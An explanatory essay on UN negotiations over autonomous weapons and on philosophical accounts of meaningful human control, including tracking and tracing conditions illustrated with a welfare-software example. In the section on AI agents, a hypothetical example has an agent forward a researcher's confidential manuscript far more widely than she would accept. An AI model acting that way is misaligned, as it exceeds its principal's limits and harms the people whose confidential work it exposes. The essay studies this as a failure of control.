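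The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The commander of the base doesn't know when the gun will fire either, but this is tolerable because she knows what kind of object it will fire at, and roughly where. Limits set in advance can replace a decision in the moment only to the extent that they settle those questions.

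According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN talks, Robert in den Bosch, asked governments in 2025 whether the laws of war always require direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly beforehand.

### What governments disagree about

Hardly any government says that machines should fight without human control. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia called human control an important element in complying with the laws of war, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But it wanted to let states choose the "specific forms and methods" and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harmful effects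 of fighting.

Russia's argument has some merit. The right form of control depends on the weapon, as the base gun shows, and an accurate weapon might spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would shoot. But this benefit is a prediction, and it would be easier to believe if states published test results that others could check. If each state chooses its own form of control, others have no standard for judging it inadequate. At the same meeting, Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law.

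Turkey stated its objections most precisely. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session before governments adopted their text in September, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On Turkey's reading, a weapon may act autonomously, including to protect itself, within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. The gun at the base would easily fit this description. A weapon that searches a whole province for a month might also fit, because this reading doesn't limit how broad the parameters can be.

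Other positions fall in between. In 2021 China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In September 2026 it favoured developing rules by consensus within the existing UN convention. The United Kingdom also wanted the work to stay within the convention, under a new mandate that could win broad support, and did not call for a treaty. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start as soon as possible.

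Campaigners also distrust vague agreement. In a statement to the talks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned of weapons whose human oversight is "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" only in name. It argued that such oversight would make the weapons look lawful without working as a safeguard. Green makes a similar argument about human reviewers in government. Whichever adjective is used, GCSP wanted it to mean that the person understands the context and has the mental and physical capacity to question what the system does.

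### The text that governments agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so a few can block a proposal that most support, as happened at the convention's review conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on a treaty. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support, and the conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022.

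A group of government experts then worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements that a future agreement might contain. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), avoids the word "meaningful" and asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. States should also take several practical measures:

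- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects

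Apart from deactivating the weapon, nearly all of these measures are decisions people make beforehand, and even deactivation may be automatic. The draft gives no figures, so a commander could set a duration of one night or three months and comply with the wording either way, provided that she could still anticipate and control the effects. The measures are also weaker than the prohibition, because they are worded only as things states "should" do.

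The General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has supported the work by large margins. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, reports that 161 states backed a resolution in 2024 and 156 backed the following year's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2025 draft called for completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025. Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) affirms that human rights law, as well as the laws of war, applies to these weapons, which is relevant to the ICRC's worry about police use.

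The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. A weapon's capability determines whether it counts as autonomous, so calling a gun defensive doesn't exempt it. In den Bosch also explained that if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they specify only a class, such as "any incoming rocket", and the weapon selects objects within it, the weapon is autonomous. The American directive draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

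The final report is weaker than the draft in several places. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The final report still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but it covers only the laws of war instead of all international law. It no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

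Dropping the requirements for predictability and reliability matters most for control that people exercise in advance. A commander who approves each shot can compensate for an erratic weapon by refusing some of its suggestions, but one who sets limits at 8 p.m. has to rely on the weapon to keep to them all night. The ICRC had called these requirements essential to meaningful human control, and they correspond to the first item on Roff and Moyes's list. The report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, as In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting. This requirement may provide some of the same protection as the deleted words.

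States even negotiated the order of the words. The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", which could suggest that the control need not be human. In a United Nations transcript, Greece says it preferred the original but can accept the change, because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations. Human Rights Watch counts 70 of them among the convention's voting members, a majority. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the review conference in Geneva start negotiations on rules.

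The conference ended on 21 November with no commitment to binding rules. States agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

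Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that states chose "develop" instead, while the Los Angeles Times gives the word as "elaborate". RTS broadcasts in French, so the difference may come from translation. The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate". The new mandate is stronger in at least two respects, since it sets a date and starts from an agreed text. The conference's president said that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can regulate.

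Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but under the new schedule an accord, if states reach one, would come two years later.

The major military powers take part in the convention, but each of them can veto the rules. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. No single government could then block the text, and it could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty without them might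 still discourage its members from buying such weapons and companies from making them.

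## Meaningful human control as responsiveness to human reasons

Governments can agree on the words "control and human judgment" without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. Some philosophers define meaningful control by its purpose, as enough control over a system to make it fair to hold somebody responsible for what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the best-known definition of this kind. They started from autonomous weapons but also wanted it to cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars. Their definition suits systems that work with little human contact because it doesn't require anyone to watch them.

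### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. If an ordinary machine injures someone, people usually hold the operator responsible for misusing it or the manufacturer for building it badly. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither may be able to predict what it will do.

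Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself for an unlawful killing, and found none of these satisfactory. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it, he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an autonomous AI system may have no human operator, which would rule out the usual practice of holding the operator responsible. It warns that responsibility for AI agents may become too diffuse to have any force.

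In a responsibility gap, no one is responsible, which is different from not knowing who is. If a programmer sabotages a system and deletes the records, she is responsible even if nobody ever finds out. Better records would help identify the responsible person in such cases, but they can't close a responsibility gap.

Responsibility gaps also arise when groups of people make decisions without machines. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about procedures in which several people judge, for example, job candidates on several criteria. If such a procedure has neither a responsibility gap nor what they call fragmented responsibility, one person must be dictating the outcome. Some gaps may therefore be worth accepting so that people can share decisions, and the question for AI is whether its gaps bring any comparable benefit.

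### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of everyday responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. According to this theory, a person can be responsible for an action even if it has ordinary causes in her brain and upbringing. What matters is the mechanism that leads to the action. She has "guidance control" if the mechanism meets two requirements:

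- It responds to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it recognises strong reasons for or against an action and leads her to act on them.
- It is her own. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of this, and she has good evidence for both beliefs.

Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, know that she ought to go out, and be unable to do so. Her mechanism fails the first requirement, so it would be unfair to blame her. The second requirement excludes cases such as brainwashing, in which a person's behaviour may respond to somebody else's reasons rather than her own. It doesn't excuse a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, because she chose to rely on the coin and remains responsible for the result.

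Fischer and Ravizza were mainly interested in what happens inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the mechanism can also include machines and other people. If a commander attacks with an autonomous weapon, the weapon is part of the mechanism through which she acts. One can then ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza ask of a mind.

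### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition adapts the requirement of responsiveness. It requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The system must also respond to the relevant facts, since a weapon can't spare children if it doesn't detect them.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the truth as a thermometer follows the temperature. Suppose a commander has good reason not to attack if children are present. Her weapon tracks this reason if it would attack when there are no children and hold its fire when there are. Tracking therefore depends as much on what the weapon would do in other situations as on what it did in the actual one.

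For this reason, good results are weak evidence of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The *tracing* condition adapts the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who meets both of these requirements:

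1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

Philosophers use "tracing" for cases in which a person's responsibility comes from something she did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she hits someone, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's past to a chain of people. If a pilot can't prevent a crash because of a fault she couldn't have discovered, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors she relied on.

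They call both conditions necessary but don't claim that together they are sufficient. Later work sometimes treats them as sufficient too. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), for example, adapts the account to scientific research. It interprets the account as designed for systems that involve many people, and says that meaningful control exists as long as the conditions hold for some of those people.

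### Control without anyone watching

Neither condition requires the responsible person to act at a particular time or place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a person can be in control without being close to the effects in space or time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly describes tracking as an indirect, chain-like form of control, in which a system's behaviour can stem from the will of a designer or legislator even if no human acts directly.

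Watching isn't sufficient for meaningful human control either. An operator who approves every shot by reflex is present at each decision, but the result doesn't depend on any reason she has.

The conditions still require work while a system runs. "Demonstrably and verifiably" means that somebody has to test the system, and a test in March may be weak evidence of how it behaves in September if the facts or the relevant reasons have changed. The one person who understands the system may also leave. People can therefore have meaningful control over a system without watching it, but they will probably lose that control before long if nobody checks that the conditions still hold.

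Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty that applies before a system operates. Anyone who plans to rely on the system should find out whether it will let her do what she ought to do, and its designers should make this reasonably easy. For an unattended system, this check may be the deployer's last good opportunity to discover a problem before it affects anyone.

### A welfare system with no caseworker

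Suppose a welfare agency requires recipients to confirm their income by the 20th of each month. By law, it suspends payments to people who miss the deadline without a good reason, such as being in hospital. Software makes the decisions overnight, and no caseworker sees them. In a typical month, 10,000 people miss the deadline. Of these, 300 are in hospital and the rest have no good reason.

The agency first trains a model on its caseworkers' past decisions. Patients used to explain their absence by telephone, and the training data don't include the calls, so the model learns to suspend everyone who is late. It agrees with the caseworkers 97% of the time, which may look impressive in a test report, but it suspends all 300 patients. To test for tracking, the agency could take the file of someone who is late, add a hospital admission and leave everything else as it was. The decision should change,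 but it doesn't, so the model fails. (Robodebt would have failed a similar test, because its calculation came out the same whether someone had earned her income steadily or all in one half of the year.)

This design meets the tracing condition. The programme's director knows that she will have to answer for wrongful suspensions, and she has a clear report about the flaw in her inbox. She hasn't read it, but she is in a position to understand the problem, which is all the condition requires. The patients have lost their payments through a failure of control, but there is no responsibility gap, because it is fair to blame the director for ignoring the report.

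The agency then replaces the model with a rule that checks hospital records before it suspends anyone. The rule works for 297 of the 300 patients. The other three are in private clinics, which don't share their records. If the rule counts as responsive enough, the software meets the tracking condition.

But the knowledge needed for tracing is divided between the contractor's engineers and the director. The engineers know about the private clinics but assume that officials will deal with those patients, since policy is the officials' job. The director accepts responsibility for the suspensions but, after poor training, believes that the records cover every hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with programmers and military commanders, and think it arguably creates a responsibility gap. Perhaps the engineers should have said something or the director should have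 asked, but if both had good excuses, it would be hard to find anyone who could fairly be blamed for what happened to the three patients.

In the last design, the agency keeps the same software but trains the director properly. She learns about the private clinics, sets up same-day emergency payments for people the software wrongly suspends, and accepts that she must justify leaving the flaw in place. Both conditions now hold, even though nobody is awake when the software makes its decisions.

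| Design | Tracking | Tracing | Patient in a public hospital | Patient in a private clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past decisions | Fails | Holds | Loses payment; the director is to blame | Loses payment; the director is to blame |
| Rule that checks hospital records, with divided knowledge | Holds | Fails | Keeps payment | Loses payment; arguably nobody is responsible |
| The same rule, with an informed director | Holds | Holds | Keeps payment | Loses payment but can get emergency money; the director must answer for it |

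The last two rows differ only in what people know and what they have arranged, so an auditor who examined only the code couldn't tell them apart. The informed director is much more likely to notice when the law changes. If parliament makes caring for a dying relative a good reason, she knows somebody has to add it to the rule.

Her control doesn't count as meaningful involvement under UK data protection law, because nobody considers an individual recipient's case before the software suspends the payment.

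### Making the conditions usable

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to make software respond to the relevant moral reasons. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) tries to make tracking more specific, using the example of cars that a person drives part of the time. According to Baum and colleagues, the paper orders reasons by their distance from the action. A *proximal* reason is close in time and narrow, such as the intention to brake now. A *distal* reason is more remote and broader, such as the plan to get home safely or a norm that road users share. A car can always brake, merge and give way correctly and still fail to track its driver's distal reasons, for example if she wants a safe journey and it prioritizes speed.

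The distinction is especially important for systems without an operator. In the welfare example, nobody has any intention about tonight's suspensions. The relevant reasons are all distal, such as the aim of supporting people who can't support themselves. Designers have to turn such aims into rules, and if they get the rules wrong, there is nobody like a driver who would notice within a minute.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that engineers can design for:

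- People define explicitly in which morally significant situations the system should operate, and the AI stays within them.
- The people and the AI have suitable and compatible representations of the situation.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

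The operational design domain used for cars describes the conditions in which a system *can* work. The first property extends it to the conditions in which the system *ought* to work. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but people ought not to use it as one. The welfare agency's software can suspend payments during a flood, when the post isn't running, but the agency might well decide that it shouldn't.

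One of their two test cases is a hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions, and a model uses their facial expressions, words and tone of voice to score them on traits such as creativity. The developers trained the model on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer chooses a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

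The second property seems to fail here. The employer believes it is measuring creativity with less bias than a human interviewer, while the model reproduces whatever patterns linked faces and voices to good reviews in the past. The third is also a problem if a recruiter has to answer for unfair rejections, because she can change how many people fail by moving the pass mark, but not the grounds on which they fail. Most of the responsibility should lie with those who chose and built the system.

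Cavalcante Siebert and her or his co-authors arrived at the properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers.

 They offer them as practical guidance, so it remains to be shown how much a system with all four reduces responsibility gaps.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws on work about weapons, surgery and especially driving to propose nine principles for any autonomous system. Its framework arranges people by their distance from the technology, with users and remote supervisors closest, then designers and trainers, then regulators and society at large. In earlier work on automated driving, Calvert and others proposed a score for the tracing condition, based on how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. More recent work on cars includes *Operationalising Meaningful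 Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026).

Calvert's framework also describes two ways control can improve over time. In *distal updating*, designers or regulators deliberately change a system or retrain its users. In *proximal updating*, users learn from experience, or the system learns by itself. Low-contact systems have few users who could learn from experience, so they depend mostly on distal updating. Learning by the system is a doubtful substitute, because a model that retrains itself every month may become better at following the wrong property, and a director who understood it in March may no longer understand it in June. Such learning improves human control only if somebody retests both conditions afterwards.

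### Applying the account to AI agents

Baum and colleagues apply the account to AI agents. They propose that a person write down an agent's purposes and limits, and later revise them, to make the agent track distal reasons. A human assistant learns many of these reasons through training and conversation, and her manager can ask whether she understands why something matters. An agent offers no reliable equivalent, so the person in charge has to state their reasons explicitly.

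In one of their examples, an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. It has a sensible reason each time, perhaps that the recipient asked for the manuscript and works in the field, but together the messages circulate confidential work far more widely than the researcher would accept. The agent has tracked the proximal reasons for sending each message but not the researcher's distal reason for keeping the work confidential.

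Writing the reason down may not be enough. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Kilov and others, which found that language models did well on neat ethical cases but struggled to identify the morally relevant features of cluttered ones. An agent could correctly apply a confidentiality rule to every document it recognises as confidential and still send out a confidential draft because the only warning was in an earlier e-mail.

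They also attribute different failures to different parties. If the researcher writes a careless set of limits or never reads the logs, she is at fault. If she does her part and the software can't represent her limits or doesn't follow them, the provider is answerable. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, since one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

Baum and colleagues restrict this analysis to a single person who supervises one or more agents. They exclude agents that negotiate with each other and supervisors that are institutions. This leaves out many of the deployments where a gap is most likely, such as a welfare agency that uses agents from several providers.

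### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires that the reasons be human and relevant but doesn't specify whose they must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow them to come from designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as operators. In the welfare example, a minister may want to save money, while the director wants to protect patients.

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher who also worked on the four properties, argued in 2022 that a system should track *normative* reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever happens to motivate someone. Baum and colleagues explain that he saw a difficulty with this. On some moral theories, such as many forms of consequentialism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. A patient's inability to buy food is then a reason for the director, the engineers and a stranger alike, so we can't tell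 which of them is responsible from the fact that the software responds to it.

Baum and colleagues reply that people have reasons because of their roles. The director has a particular reason to protect these patients because she runs the programme that pays them. The reply works where roles are clear, and Baum and colleagues accept that it limits the account to such cases. But the roles of the director and the engineers were unclear, since each expected the other to deal with the private clinics.

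It may be simpler if tracking determined whether the system responds to good reasons, and tracing alone determined who is responsible. This seems to lose little, because tracing already covers who understands the system and whose role exposes them to other people's moral reactions.

### Too lax or too demanding

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, a minister who, to save money, knowingly uses software that suspends hospital patients has meaningful control over it.

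They accept this consequence and regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent responsibility gaps, since it is clear who is responsible in either case. But it makes the phrase a poor assurance to the public, who may take "meaningful human control" to mean that the system is acceptable. Veluwenkamp's reading avoids this problem because the minister's wish isn't a good enough reason to take money from patients. But it also places the software outside meaningful human control while the minister is fully responsible for it, so control and responsibility are less closely linked than the account suggests.

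Tracing can also be too easy to satisfy. As worded, it requires one person to have the right understanding but not the power to change anything. A junior engineer may understand the flaw, feel responsible for it and have no authority to correct it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want more, since they expect tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require this power in their third property, and Calvert's version of tracing includes the ability to act.

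The same condition may be too demanding for complex systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it is used, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators. A large AI system could require more knowledge than any one person has.

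One remedy is to make the task easier. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it drives in a lane separate from them. The welfare agency could likewise let its software suspend only people who have written to say they no longer need the benefit. The director would then have much less to understand, although the agency would need caseworkers for everyone else.

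The account also doesn't specify how responsive a system must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on context, so a healthcare robot should respond more to signs of distress than a shop robot. They give no figure, and responding properly to 297 patients out of 300 could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on what happens to the other three. Someone has to set the threshold, and the deployer shouldn't do so alone.

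### Whether responsibility requires control

Baum and colleagues argue that a person can be responsible without having controlled the harmful act and without being at fault. They draw on their co-author, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who calls this *strict moral answerability*. Suppose the researcher set sensible limits and checked her agent conscientiously, but it leaked a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. She still owes the draft's author an answer, which might be a justification, an excuse or an apology. Blame becomes appropriate only if she has no adequate justification or excuse.

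The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. The researcher could take precautions against leaks in general, even if she couldn't foresee this one, and the reasons for those precautions are the same ones that count against the leak.

If Kiener is right, somebody may have to answer for what happened to the three patients in private clinics even when tracing fails. The director's role gave her an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and her ignorance would count as an excuse, but she would still owe an explanation. That would close part of the gap. It wouldn't compensate the patients, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question.

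Different kinds of responsibility therefore seem to require different amounts of control. The law can make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault, and a person may owe an explanation just because they had the relevant role. Blame and punishment require more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and tracking and tracing are most useful for deciding whether someone had these.

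### Blaming the nearest person

When a highly automated system fails, people may blame the human operator closest to the failure, even if that operator had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

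When a low-contact system fails, no operator is present, but someone is always closest to the failure. In the welfare example, that person might be the helpline clerk who relied on her screen when she told a patient that the suspension was correct. It might also be the patient, whom the agency could blame for missing the deadline.

Tracing helps resist this by directing attention to people who understood the system, though they may be far from the failure. The clerk had no access to the rule and no reason to doubt it. The third property supports the same conclusion, since she had no authority to restore the payment.

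But an organisation could also use the tracing condition to create a scapegoat. If the condition requires at least one responsible person, the easiest way to comply on paper is to write a name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a legal duty to take responsibility isn't enough if a commander lacks the training and experience to regard the system's actions as her own. An auditor could give the named person 20 new cases and ask her to predict the software's decisions. The auditor could also ask whether she can stop the software without anyone's permission. If she can do neither, the organisation has made her the person to blame without giving her control.
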